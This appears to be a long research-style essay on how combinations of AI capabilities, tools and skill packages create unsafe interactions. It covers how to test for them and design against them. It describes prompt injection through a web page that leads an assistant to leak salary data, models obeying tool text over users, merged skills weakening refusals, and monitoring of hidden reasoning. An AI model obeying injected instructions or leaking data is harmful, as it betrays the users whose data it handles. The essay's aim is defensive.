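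Claude Code causes bypass by design, because it lists only the personal package when a personal and a project package share a name. In a public report that Yan and colleagues cite, a developer asked for a project's package and got a personal copy, which started working on an unrelated project. The bypass was incomplete in the experiment, though, as the models still found and read the hidden package's files in 29.2% of runs.

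The type of interaction in the same 81 pairs of packages can also change with where the user installs them. When the added package was in the personal folder, use of the original fell by 35.0 points. When both were in the project, the model had to choose between them, which is non-determinism, and use of the original fell by 16.9 points. The contents of two packages are therefore not enough to classify their interaction.

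In the constructed loop, both packages meet their own requirements, as the mailing list and the automatic reply did. Two ordinary programs might stop once the manuals agreed, but a language model could keep the loop going by wording a sentence slightly differently each time.

### A leak without a type

The cause of the salary leak is on Cameron's list, but the leak fits none of the five types well. No tool weakens, blocks or endlessly restarts another. The rule for invocation order would flag the leak, since reading the folder and then sending a message can leak data, while the reverse order can't. But that rule would also flag every useful pair of tools in which one supplies what the other needs.

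*CoSA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures among skill packages, in which one package's output loses its restrictions when another reuses it. Nhlabatsi and colleagues give a similar telephone example, separately from the five types. A caller hides their number, the person they called uses automatic recall to ring back, and the number appears on that person's itemised bill. Recall and billing both work correctly, but the caller's number is no longer secret.

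The five types miss such cases because they compare two triggered behaviours, and a safety property is a fixed rule for the whole system. Shehata and colleagues have a separate category for fixed rules that interact with behaviours, but in all five of its types the rule gets in the way of the behaviour. In one example, a boiler's safety limit of 45 °C prevents a washing machine from getting water at 55 °C. A safety tester worries about the opposite, that the washing machine will get its water and break the limit. The scheme also compares only two elements at a time, so it has no entry for a leak that takes three tools.

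Nhlabatsi and colleagues removed one type that comes closer, called dependence, in which one feature works only if another does. They reasoned that such a feature can't meet its requirements alone, so combining it with others can't break requirements it had already met. But harm can depend on several features in the same way, as the salary leak did.

### Shared weights

Suppose a developer merges a maths skill and a coding skill into one model, and the merged model refuses fewer harmful requests. To apply the detection rules, the developer would need to know what triggers each skill and in which state it starts. Neither is clear, because the changed weights take part in every response, even those that involve no maths or code. The two skills don't compete for a file or named variable that an engineer could watch. They also have no call order. If they were trained one after the other, that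 order is part of the model's history, but nobody can see it in a running system.

Shehata and colleagues would not expect their scheme to cover this case. They tried it on 37 examples from earlier classifications, and it missed four, all caused by how engineers had built the system. The requirement to solve maths problems does not conflict with the requirement to refuse harmful requests, so if merging the skills makes the model refuse less, the cause is the method of building it.

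Effects in shared weights are also graded, which makes it hard to say whether an interaction exists at all. In the earlier example, the refusal margin is 1.0 and four skills each lower it by 0.3. For performance, Apel and colleagues count features as interacting only if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and by that test these skills don't interact. Their test for faults is whether a specification is violated. By that test the skills do interact, with order three, because the model complies only when all four are combined. If an attacker's wording lowers the margin by a further 0.5, two skills are enough, because 1.0 − 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.1, and the order is one. The order therefore depends on the request as well as on the skills.

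Interactions are also harder to identify in AI models because a model's behavior can vary by chance. A telephone switch with a given set of features either connects Alice to Carol or doesn't, but a model may refuse a request nine times and comply the tenth. Researchers have to choose what failure rate counts as a violation and run enough trials to estimate the model's actual rate before they can say that two capabilities interact.

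Some failures, including those involving tools and packages, also depend as much on the model's disposition as on the combination. Opening the wrong package first was harmful for Haiku 4.5 but not for Opus 5, and only some Claude models complied with the earlier dropper request. Any table of interacting packages would therefore need to specify the model.

### Using the types as a checklist

The types are still useful for tools and skill packages. Kästner and colleagues recommend the survey by Nhlabatsi and colleagues as a guide for inspecting pairs of components by hand, and its five types are easy to rephrase as questions. Could the same request start either package? Does one undo part of what the other achieves? Does the result change if they run in the other order? Can one hide or disable the other? Can each package's output start the other? The engineer also has to check the rules for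 the whole system against all the packages together, because asking the five questions would not reliably reveal the salary leak.

The question about requests alone would identify many cases. Yan and colleagues estimate that 23.5% of installed packages share a project with another that does the same job. Among the packages they judged in projects that had copied a whole collection, the share was 37%. But someone has to read the packages, not just compare their descriptions. When the researchers paired packages from different projects, most pairs with fairly similar descriptions did different jobs.

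Kästner and colleagues expect this kind of reasoning to work for learned components mainly when they interact through shared resources or their surroundings. When capabilities share weights, the broad category that Blair and colleagues use, a feature that behaves differently when others are present, fits but covers nearly every case. A developer who finds that a merged model refuses less can classify the result as negative impact, but almost any other loss would get the same label, so it doesn't help the developer choose which merge to test next.

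## Can unsafe combinations be found before release?

A developer who can't tell in advance which merge or tool is risky might try to test every combination. A system with n capabilities has 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more. For twenty capabilities, that is 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,555 combinations in total.

Each combination needs many runs because a model may fail only occasionally. If 3,000 randomly drawn runs show no failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such runs is below about 0.1%. Testing all 190 pairs this way takes 570,000 runs, and testing every triple takes another 3.4 million. The 95% confidence applies to each bound separately. To be 95% confident that the bounds for all 190 pairs hold at once, the developer would need about 8,240 failure-free runs per pair, or nearly 1.6 million in total.

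Running 3,000 tests of the full system with all twenty capabilities switched on would take much less testing than checking each combination separately, but it could miss an unsafe combination because a typical run uses only a few capabilities. Suppose each run uses three capabilities chosen at random, and one particular triple leaks data in 10% of the runs that use it. The 3,000 runs would include that triple two or three times on average, and the chance of seeing at least one leak would be about 23%. The overall leak rate would be under 0.01%, far below the developer's limit, but a user whose daily work needed that triple would have a leak about once every ten runs.

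### Reading the features in pairs

The simplest method is for someone who understands two features to read their descriptions and work out what they would do together. At ten minutes a pair, one engineer could check 190 pairs in about four working days. The 1,140 triples would take about five weeks.

Hall found many of the email interactions partly in this way. The method is weak because it depends on which situations the reader thinks of. That may be why Hall did not report the three interactions within one user's mail, although Calder and Miller note that Hall may have stopped after finding one example for each pair.

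Inspection carries over well to tools and skill packages, whose code and instructions an engineer can read. SkillReact's scan automates a crude version of it, but most of its hits were false alarms, so somebody still has to read the flagged packages. Skills in shared weights give an engineer much less to read. The training data for a maths skill and a coding skill would look like ordinary maths and programs, even if the merged model later refused fewer harmful requests.

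### Checking every state of a model

Calder and Miller's search of email features did not depend on anybody's imagination. It had four steps:

1. They wrote a simplified model of an email system, with several users and a mail server.
2. For each feature, they wrote down a property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what always or eventually happens. The property for filtering is □¬p, where □ means "always", ¬ means "not" and p means that a user has received a message from the blocked sender.
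3. They ran a model checker on each feature alone to confirm that its property held.
4. They switched on two features at a time and checked the properties again. When a property failed, the checker produced a sequence of events that led to the failure.

One of the eight interactions the checker found is between mail filtering and automatic replies. Bob has automatic replies on and filters out Alice's mail. When Alice writes to him, the filter discards her message, so she never gets the reply that the feature is supposed to send. Bob may well prefer this, so a person still has to decide which of the checker's findings are faults.

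The checks needed little computing even in 2003. Checking automatic replies alone took under six minutes and covered about 2.5 million states, and an overnight run on one PC was enough for all the pairs. Calder and Miller also extended the results to any number of users by replacing all the users outside the interaction with a single process that could send any message at any time. They found no new interactions.

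Building the model was the hard part and took considerable time and expertise. Realistic mail addresses produced too many states, so the researchers used small whole numbers instead. They also reduced each message's text to one bit recording whether it was encrypted. This loses little for email, because forwarding works the same way whatever the message contains.

An AI agent acts on what a message says, so its text can't be reduced to one bit so easily. An engineer could assume the worst, as Calder and Miller did for the other users, and write a simplified model in which the language model may make any permitted tool call after reading outside text. The checker would then find the salary leak at once, or prove it impossible if the tools' permissions rule it out. But it would raise the same alarm for a language model that rarely leaks salaries as for one that often does, because the simplified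 model leaves out how likely each tool call is. Nobody knows how to write such a simplified model for two skills in the same weights.

### How many features does a failure need?

Calder and Miller stopped at pairs because earlier evidence suggested that three-way interactions with no sign of the problem in any pair were extremely rare. If this is true in general, 190 tests can find most of the problems that a million would find.

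*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) argues that if every fault in a system needs at most n conditions to trigger it, testing all combinations of n conditions is effectively as good as testing everything. The paper's data, together with earlier studies, showed that failures in several kinds of software came from combinations of relatively few conditions. NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, reports in *Our Research Program* that later work on thousands of failure reports found that all or nearly all failures involved at most six variables.

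Testing all pairs finds faults less reliably than testing all triples. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites studies in which testing all pairs would reveal 50% to 97% of faults. Testing all triples detected roughly 90% in each of four studies. NIST lists data from medical devices, a browser, a server and a NASA database, nearly all of it on naturally occurring faults rather than ones researchers planted.

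Apel and colleagues found larger interactions, but they counted different things in different programs.

| Program | Features | What the researchers counted | Visible to users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 9,102 | Blocks of code that depend on several options | No |
| BusyBox (Unix utilities) | 792 | Function calls that happen only with several features on | No |
| GCC (compilers) | 171 | Reported faults that need several command-line options | Yes |
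| Apache (web server) | 9 | Changes in speed that the separate features don't explain | Yes |

All four programs had interactions among three or more features, and most interactions involved no more than ten. The researchers saw this as a warning against testing only pairs of features. But few of the interactions that users could notice were large, so the results are compatible with NIST's limit of six variables per failure.

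Testing every configuration of a program gives stronger evidence, because it shows what a smaller sample would have missed. *Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017) did this for JHipster, an open-source tool for building web applications, which had more than 26,000 configurations. A sample of 126 was enough to find every fault, but the researchers knew this only because they had tested the rest. Testing all of them found only about 0.02 distinct faults per hundred configurations, and according to the paper, JHipster's own developers lacked the resources to do it.

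There seems to be no comparable evidence on how many capabilities a typical safety failure in an AI model needs. Liu tested all 32 subsets of five agent components but measured task performance rather than safety. The harness updates that Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested show that pairwise testing can miss failures, but not how many capabilities are typically involved.

The software figures may also not apply to language models. Kuhn and colleagues limited their argument to variables that take a few discrete values, and to software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. A prompt can be any text, and an agent's behaviour may depend on everything it has read and done in the last hour.

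### Covering all pairs in a few tests

One test can check many pairs at once. A *covering array* is a list of test configurations in which every group of t features appears in every possible combination of settings. The array below covers all pairs of the office assistant's three tools, because any two columns contain off–off, off–on, on–off and on–on.

| Test | File reading | Web reading | Message sending |
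|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Four tests replace the eight possible ones. They also miss the salary leak, which needs all three tools on.

The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of capabilities. For twenty capabilities, eight tests cover every pair. The first test has every capability off, which covers the case where both members of a pair are off. Each capability is on in four of the other seven tests, and no two capabilities have the same set of four. There are 35 such sets, enough for all twenty. Any two sets share at least one test, because 4 + 4 is more than 7, so every pair is on together at least once. Because the sets differ but are the same size, each capability is also on at least once while the other is off.

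An array in LogiGear Magazine covers every three-way combination of ten on–off features in 13 tests, whereas testing every full configuration would take 1,024. Engineers usually build such arrays with software, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several tools, including ACTS and PICT. NIST considers arrays that cover combinations of up to six features practical for most applications. In practice, arrays must also leave out impossible configurations, such as those that include a feature without another it requires. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) addresses this problem.

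With 3,000 runs for each configuration, the eight tests for twenty capabilities would take 24,000 runs instead of 570,000. But this reduction depends on the agent using every capability that is on. Each of the seven later configurations has about eleven capabilities on, which form 55 to 60 pairs. If the tester has to write a separate task for each of those pairs, the seven configurations need about 400 kinds of task, more than the original 190. The array reduces the work only if a single task uses many capabilities together.

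A safeguard can also hide a failure. If the approval step happens to be on in every tested configuration that has all three of the office assistant's tools, the salary leak will not appear.

Covering arrays suit AI models better when every test has to set each variable to some value. Suppose a tester varies the language of a request (ten values), its format (four), and whether reasoning, tools and a system prompt are present. This gives 10 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 320 combinations, but 40 tests can cover every pair of values. Those tests would include, for example, at least one harmful request in Bengali inside an image.

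There appears to be no published test of this kind for a language model's capabilities. Researchers have used coverage for other purposes. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* cites a 2018 paper on combinatorial testing of deep learning systems. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Transformer-based Language Models* (2026) examines whether the neurons a set of tests activates indicate how varied the tests are. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon and Chenouard, 2026) applies coverage to the prompts from which models write programs. Tests guided by its measure found over 30% more faults in the programs than tests guided by ordinary code coverage. A tester using neuron or prompt coverage could still leave a dangerous pair of capabilities untested.

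### Measuring an interaction

The methods so far look for outright failures. A tester can also measure whether two capabilities together change a failure rate by more than their separate effects would suggest. Let R(A) be the harmful compliance rate of a model with capability A, and define R(B), R(AB) and R(none) in the same way. The *interaction contrast* is

I = R(AB) − R(A) − R(B) + R(none).

If the effects simply add up, I is zero.

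*On the Relation of External and Internal Feature Interactions* (Kolesnikov, Apel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from performance. An audio service can handle 100 listeners. Either compression or encryption alone reduces this to 85. With both, it can handle 80, so the contrast is 80 − 85 − 85 + 100 = 10. The service can handle ten more listeners than it could if the two reductions simply added up, because compressed audio is smaller and quicker to encrypt.

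Whether there is an interaction, and in which direction, can depend on the scale. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests, with 4% after gaining skill A, with 6% after gaining skill B, and with 10% after gaining both. On the additive scale,

I = 10 − 4 − 6 + 2 = +2 percentage points,

so the skills do more damage together than their separate effects would predict. On a multiplicative scale, A doubles the rate and B triples it, so the prediction for both is 2% × 2 × 3 = 12%. The actual rate is lower than that:

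R(AB) · R(none) / (R(A) · R(B)) = (10 × 2) / (4 × 6) ≈ 0.83.

By this measure, the skills partly offset each other.

The right scale depends on the purpose. The additive scale suits a developer who wants to know how many extra harmful answers to expect. In 10,000 harmful requests, A adds 200 harmful answers, B adds 400, and the two together add 800. The multiplicative scale is more natural for independent safeguards. If one filter lets through 20% of attacks and another lets through 30%, the two together let through 6%. Neither contrast may matter much for a release decision, since a company that allows a harmful-answer rate of at most 5% would reject the combined model on either scale.

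Measuring the contrast also takes many runs, because it combines the sampling errors of four rates. With 1,000 runs of each version, the 95% interval around the +2 points in the example extends about 2.8 points on either side, so the true value could be zero. Narrowing the interval to one point on either side would take about 7,850 runs per version. Testing all pairs of twenty capabilities requires 211 versions (190 with two capabilities, twenty with one and one with none), or about 1.7 million runs at that precision.

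A complete set of contrasts for pairs would miss the salary leak, just as pairwise tests would, because every contrast is zero when the third tool is absent.

### The missing off switch

To compute the contrast, a tester needs versions of the system with and without each capability. This is easy in a product line, because the developer changes an option and rebuilds the program. Kolesnikov and colleagues measured every configuration allowed by the feature models of the encryption library mbedTLS (1,921 configurations) and the database engine SQLite (1,533), running each benchmark 30 times.

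Nobody can build the same language model without its knowledge of French or its ability to write code, because its skills share weights and the training that produced those abilities also shaped everything else. A tester has to use a substitute for the model without the skill, and each substitute changes something different.

Tool toggles come closest to a real switch, because a developer can remove the message tool, run the same task and compare the results without changing the weights. The switch may be incomplete, since an agent that has lost its file tool can still read files if it has a command line. Removing a tool also changes the model's instructions, and that change alone may affect its behaviour. A toggle removes only access to the tool, so the model can still write a persuasive message.

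Adapters work as switches for skills that developers trained separately. With adapters for A and B, developers can test all four versions in the contrast: the base model, the base with either adapter, and the base with both. This is probably the best available design for studying interactions in shared weights. But switching an adapter off removes only the extra training. If the base model already writes fairly good code, the contrast measures how the additional coding practice interacts with other skills, not how coding ability as a whole does. The results also may not apply to a model that learned both skills in a single round of training.

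Earlier checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from before a round of training, are convenient because most developers already have them. If a developer trained A and then B, it can get R(none), R(A) and R(AB) from the checkpoints, but not R(B), because no version of the model has B without A. The developer can get R(B) by going back to the first checkpoint and training only B, but this takes another training run. Developers also tend to change several things between checkpoints, so a difference in safety may come from something other than the new skill, such as new safety data.

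Unlearning tries to remove an ability from a finished model. It would be the most useful substitute if it worked, because it could apply to abilities from pretraining that have no adapter or checkpoint. But most of the methods Shone and Dunlap examined seemed only to hide knowledge, so the "off" version may still have the capability. Unlearning can also damage other abilities that use the same neurons, and the tester would mistake this damage for an interaction.

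Testers can avoid the problem by leaving the model unchanged and varying whether a request calls on a capability. They could send the same harmful request in plain English, in French, as a coding task, and as a coding task in French, then compare the four compliance rates to see whether using two abilities together weakens refusals. They couldn't tell from this comparison whether training one of the abilities weakened refusals everywhere, because that damage would be present in all four rates.

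### Clues inside a program

If internal signals could identify the few combinations that matter, a tester could skip the rest. In ordinary software, an engineer can look for those combinations in the source code.

Kolesnikov and colleagues compared internal and external feature interactions in mbedTLS and SQLite. An internal interaction is a function call that happens only when certain features are on, and an external one is a measurable effect on speed that the separate features don't explain. The calls were poor direct predictors of the speed effects. When the researchers guessed that every automatically detected group of calling features in mbedTLS would also affect speed together, only about 4% of the guesses were right, and they identified only three of the 16 real speed interactions.

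The calls were much more useful for ruling combinations out. Only 452 of the 134,057 valid pairs and triples of features in mbedTLS appeared together in an internal interaction. Limiting the search to those 452 made it almost 300 times smaller and kept all 16 combinations that affected speed. In SQLite, the same method reduced 524 candidates to 131 and kept all three real interactions.

This success depended on manual work. The automatic analysis had missed calls in mbedTLS that went through an indirect reference, which the library's designers used to make algorithms interchangeable. The researchers found eleven such interactions by reading the code and added them to the list. Automatic analysis alone would have missed 11 of the 16 speed interactions, which matched only these additions. An AI agent's tools are connected even less directly. The file tool's code never calls the message tool,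 because the language model receives the file tool's output and can then call the message tool itself.

Tracing data between features can reveal interactions that tracing function calls does not. *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications* describes a memory leak in the BusyBox command that lists files. One feature sorts the entries, and another lists folders within folders. The second feature frees memory by starting from the entry that was first before sorting and following the links to the rest. If sorting has moved a different entry to the front, some memory is never freed. The two features interact through memory that one writes and the other reads.

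The paper's tool explores many paths through a program, records which ones end in failure, and learns to recognise similar paths in new products. It predicted all 19 known unwanted interactions in three product lines within seconds. A version without specifications of which combinations to avoid still detected 75–100% of these interactions. Both versions need source code in which each feature's variables are identifiable. A language model's developer has access to its weights, but they aren't labelled by capability, such as maths or refusal.

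### Angles between concepts

In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which combinations of concepts a language model would get wrong without running it on them. They started from the common view that a model represents concepts as directions in its internal activity. The model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. When two concepts whose directions overlap are active together, each can partly obscure the other.

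The researchers estimated a direction for each concept from examples of that concept alone. They first subtracted the average activity for similar prompts, because the type of prompt otherwise dominated the measurements. For two concepts with one direction each, a combination's predicted difficulty depends on |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the two directions. This value is 0 at right angles, 0.5 at 60 degrees, and 1 if the directions are the same. For concepts that need several directions, the researchers averaged each direction's overlaps with the others and took the highest average.

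They tested the idea on small models trained from scratch to follow artificial commands, such as an action repeated twice. Commands with more overlap were harder for the models. The same was true of two tasks for Llama-3.2-3B:

- In two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, the researchers kept only questions for which the model knew both separate facts. Accuracy still fell as the overlap between the steps rose, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups of questions.
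- In factual questions in other languages, they compared the direction of the English fact with the directions typical of each language. The overlap predicted errors better than a simple baseline in every language tested.

The first correlation is between group averages, which hide much of the variation among individual questions, so the method would be less accurate for any single question. It also requires some combined tests, because the researchers used 10% of the data to choose which layer of the model to measure. The method could still greatly reduce testing. For twenty concepts, a developer would measure twenty sets of directions, calculate the 190 angles between them, and test only the most suspicious pairs.

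Lu and colleagues measured accuracy, not safety, and a high overlap could be good or bad for safety. A model that has trouble combining "this file is confidential" with "this address is outside the company" may send the file, so a tester worried about that failure should look for large overlaps. But if two harmless pieces of chemistry together explain how to make a poison, the danger is that the model combines them correctly, so the tester should look for small overlaps. The researchers also note that overlap between related concepts can sometimes help a model, which their measure does not account for.

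Using geometry as a safety test calls for some caution, because the safety-subspace signal missed most of the models whose refusals had been removed. That signal measured changes in weights, whereas Lu and colleagues measured activity, so its failure doesn't refute their method. But developers should check that the angles detect known safety failures before relying on them to skip tests.

### What interpretability can support now

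A complete description of a model's internal mechanisms would make the search much easier, because an engineer could look up which parts two skills share. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years working towards such a description. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that the team's priorities shifted substantially over the previous year, towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

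One reason for the change is a concern that models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so a tester who reads only its written output may miss the step where two capabilities combine. Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

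The team also uses interpretability to investigate past incidents, including recent cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. It hopes to predict how training will affect a model's alignment too, which is closer to what a developer needs before merging two skills. For now, the work focuses more on explaining why a model misbehaved, or noticing misbehaviour as it happens, than on choosing which of a million combinations to test.

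## Can unsafe combinations be prevented or resolved by design?

A developer who can't find every unsafe combination may still be able to make the untested ones harmless. Telephone engineers developed several ways to do this. Kästner and colleagues think designing for unknown interactions is probably the most powerful strategy available. A design can keep features apart to prevent some interactions, or it can include a *resolution*, a rule that decides what happens when features conflict.

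### Fixed priorities

The simplest resolution is to rank the features. In Zave's busy-line example, the switch runs only the highest-ranked treatment that applies. An ordinary program compares the ranks, so the ranking holds even for combinations of features that nobody has tried.

Language models have a similar ranking for instructions. The system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks any text that a tool returns. An assistant that always followed this ranking would have summarized the web page in the salary example without obeying the instruction hidden in it. But developers typically train models to follow the ranking, and no program compares the ranks. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), a model can still give too much weight to the lower-ranked request.

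*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how reliably 32 model configurations follow the ranking, using 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions, each run five times. In some scenarios the user asks for something the system prompt forbids, and in the others a tool returns text containing an instruction the user never gave. The table shows how often models followed the higher-ranked instruction.

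| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Grok's results show that a model can rank the system prompt above the user fairly reliably and still obey text from a tool. Opus 4.6 made no mistakes with tool text, but the scenarios came from fixed templates, so an attacker who adapts to the model might do better.

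The averages also mix serious failures with minor ones. With tool text, models resisted 80.3% of attempts to make them disclose or transmit information, but only 49.8% of attempts to change the format of the answer, such as its language. Adding a detailed warning about tool text to the system prompt raised Grok's score from 31.0% with no warning to 88.9%, while Qwen's stayed at about 5%.

#### More than three ranks

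An agent may also receive instructions from skill packages, project files and other agents. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on instructions with up to twelve priority ranks, each written as a number next to its instruction. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported that the earlier GPT-5 scored over 99% on some tests with two ranks.

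A model passed only if it followed every winning instruction. A model that followed each of ten winning instructions with probability 0.92, independently, would pass only 43% of such tasks. But accuracy still fell as the researchers added ranks and conflicts while keeping the number of winning instructions the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy dropped 24.1 percentage points between the easiest and hardest versions.

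Small changes to the numbers that kept the ranks in the same order also changed the pass-or-fail result on 16.4% of coding tasks for GPT-5.4 and 8.0% for Opus 4.6, though some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%.

Developers could divide the work of resolving conflicting instructions between a program and the model. A program can sort twelve numbers without error, but it has more trouble recognising that "indent with tabs" and "indent with two spaces" conflict, which takes some understanding of what they mean. When the conflict concerns a named setting, such as who may receive mail, the program can choose which instruction applies and give the model only that one. The model then has to judge only the conflicts that nobody could put into a fixed form.

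Training may also teach a model the wrong order of priority for instructions. Developers often use one model to judge another's answers, and *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that judges tend to prefer answers that obey the user and violate the system prompt. On a set of examples with frequent conflicts of this kind, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A model trained on such judgements could learn to follow the user over the system prompt.

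#### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

Some developers rank aims as well as sources in writing. Microsoft published a 37-page draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, describing it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models.

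According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026), Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These rules give the model a default for conflicts that its developers did not foresee. For example, if the office assistant's approval step stopped working, the assistant would leave the message unsent.

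Microsoft had not yet used the code in training when it published the draft, so there are no results on how well models follow it. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company intends the code to guide model development from 2027. A ranking of this kind also helps only when the model notices a conflict. In the example of the expense report that revealed a job search, the assistant broke no instruction and had no reason to think that finishing the task conflicted with anything.

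### A fixed order of features

Jackson and Zave's *Distributed Feature Composition* (1998) arranges telephone features in a chain. A call passes through the caller's features and then through those of the person called. Each feature can let the call through unchanged, redirect it or stop it. Signals about the outcome, such as "busy" or "no answer", travel back along the chain. A feature depends only on what reaches it from either side, so an engineer can add another without rewriting the rest.

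The engineer still has to choose the order. Zave lists several faults that five features for incoming calls can cause in combination, and the following order avoids four of them:

1. Call Blocking comes first, so a blocked caller can't get through to voice mail and leave a message.
2. Voice Mail comes next. It can take a message if the call goes unanswered anywhere further along the chain, even after forwarding.
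3. Selective Call Forwarding redirects the calls that the subscriber wants forwarded before Quiet Time can turn them away.
4. Quiet Time asks the remaining callers whether the call is urgent.
5. Parallel Ringing rings several phones and reports "busy" only when all of them have failed, so Voice Mail doesn't start while one is still ringing.

Only three of the 120 possible orders avoid all four faults. An engineer has to find a suitable order once, and the chain then applies it to every call.

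An AI developer can set a fixed order for the steps around a model in the same way. Outgoing messages might pass through a privacy filter, then an approval step, and then the message tool. Checks should come after the last step that changes the message. If a translation step came after the approval step, the assistant would send text the user had not approved.

The order of steps in an agent's task is harder to fix in advance, because the model chooses which tool to call next and may return to the same tool many times. In tests by Yan and colleagues, listing the packages in a certain order had almost no effect.

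### Managers and negotiation

Ranks and chains require somebody to know the features in advance. *Hybrid solutions to the feature interaction problem* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2003) considers a market in which competing companies cannot or will not share information about their features. It proposes two approaches that combine work done in advance with detection while the system runs.

A run-time manager sits between the telephone switch and the features. When a line is busy, the manager notifies every feature and collects their responses before any of them takes effect. If call waiting and call forwarding both try to handle the call, the manager detects the conflict and lets only one proceed. It doesn't need a description of either feature to do this, an advantage that would also be useful for skill packages written by strangers.

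The nearest AI counterpart is a guard that checks each tool call before it runs. Mou, Xue and colleagues trained such a guard in *ToolSafe*. It reads the history of the interaction, judges whether the request is harmful and whether the proposed action is connected to an attack, and gives the agent feedback. The history lets it, in principle, flag a message because of the file the agent opened earlier. But the guard is also a trained model, so it can make mistakes.

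A fixed program is more predictable. *GuardianAgentBench and the Structural Guardrail Advantage* (2026), a blog post, describes a 580-scenario test by Naik and colleagues. Checks enforced while the agent was running corrected 19.9% of the failures and added only 0.5% false positives, while defences written into the system prompt barely helped. The best combination of model and agent software was right in 74.8% of scenarios. If the checks corrected the same share of its failures, it would reach about 80%, still failing about one scenario in five.

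Negotiation goes further than a manager by looking for an outcome both sides accept. Griffeth and Velthuijsen proposed it for telephone features in the 1990s. Suppose a caller hides their number and the person called rejects anonymous calls. Programs acting for the two people could agree to show the caller's name without the number.

This works for preferences, because people can trade one for another. It is less suitable for safety properties, since a rule against sending salary data to outsiders should not be open to bargaining. An assistant can still ask its user to settle a conflict, as Android does when several apps can respond to the same request. But a user who gets dozens of such questions a day may stop reading them.

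### One rule for each shared variable

Bocovich and Atlee (2014) put the resolution on the thing that features compete for. In a self-driving car, cruise control might request 110 km/h, the map 80 and emergency braking 0. The car takes the lowest request:

v = min(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ).

Engineers don't have to compare the features in pairs. A new feature can make the car slower but never faster, and if any feature requests a safe speed, the car won't exceed it. This guarantee assumes that a lower speed is always at least as safe, which may be false on a motorway with fast traffic behind. Engineers therefore have to choose a rule for each variable, and Kästner and colleagues note that such rules are hard to transfer to other domains.

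The AI counterpart is to let data go only where every one of its sources permits. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, built a program that does this for agents. It sits between the agent and its tools, and gives each piece of data a *budget*, the set of things that tools may still do with it. When a tool t combines data x₁, …, xₖ into a result y, the new budget is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

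where Pass(t) is a limit for that tool and ∩ keeps only what all the sets have in common.

In the salary example, the rule works as follows:

1. The salary file has the budget {show to user}. The web page has the budget {show to user, send outside}.
2. The model reads both. The program can't tell which of them influences the model's later words, so it gives everything the model writes from then on the budget {show to user}.
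3. The model calls the message tool, which requires permission to send outside. The program blocks the call.

Every step either keeps or removes permissions, so no chain of tools, however long, can do something with the data that one of its original sources forbade. The only exceptions are single-use approvals, which the program accepts only for the request they were issued for. The program doesn't need to recognise the hidden instruction or have a list of forbidden combinations.

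#### Results and costs

Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 legitimate ones, three times each.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | With ChainCaps | Legitimate tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
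| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |

Most of the remaining failures occurred when data moved in ways the program couldn't detect. The program also can't track information through the model's internal state, and the theorem excludes both kinds of movement.

How much usefulness is lost depends heavily on the task. On a harder set of legitimate tasks, the program wrongly raised an objection in 45% of cases. Clearing the model's context between tasks reduced this to 20%. Unless the context is cleared, reading more files can only reduce the assistant's permissions. If an assistant reads five files and each has an independent 80% chance of permitting a certain recipient, the chance that it may still write to that recipient is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

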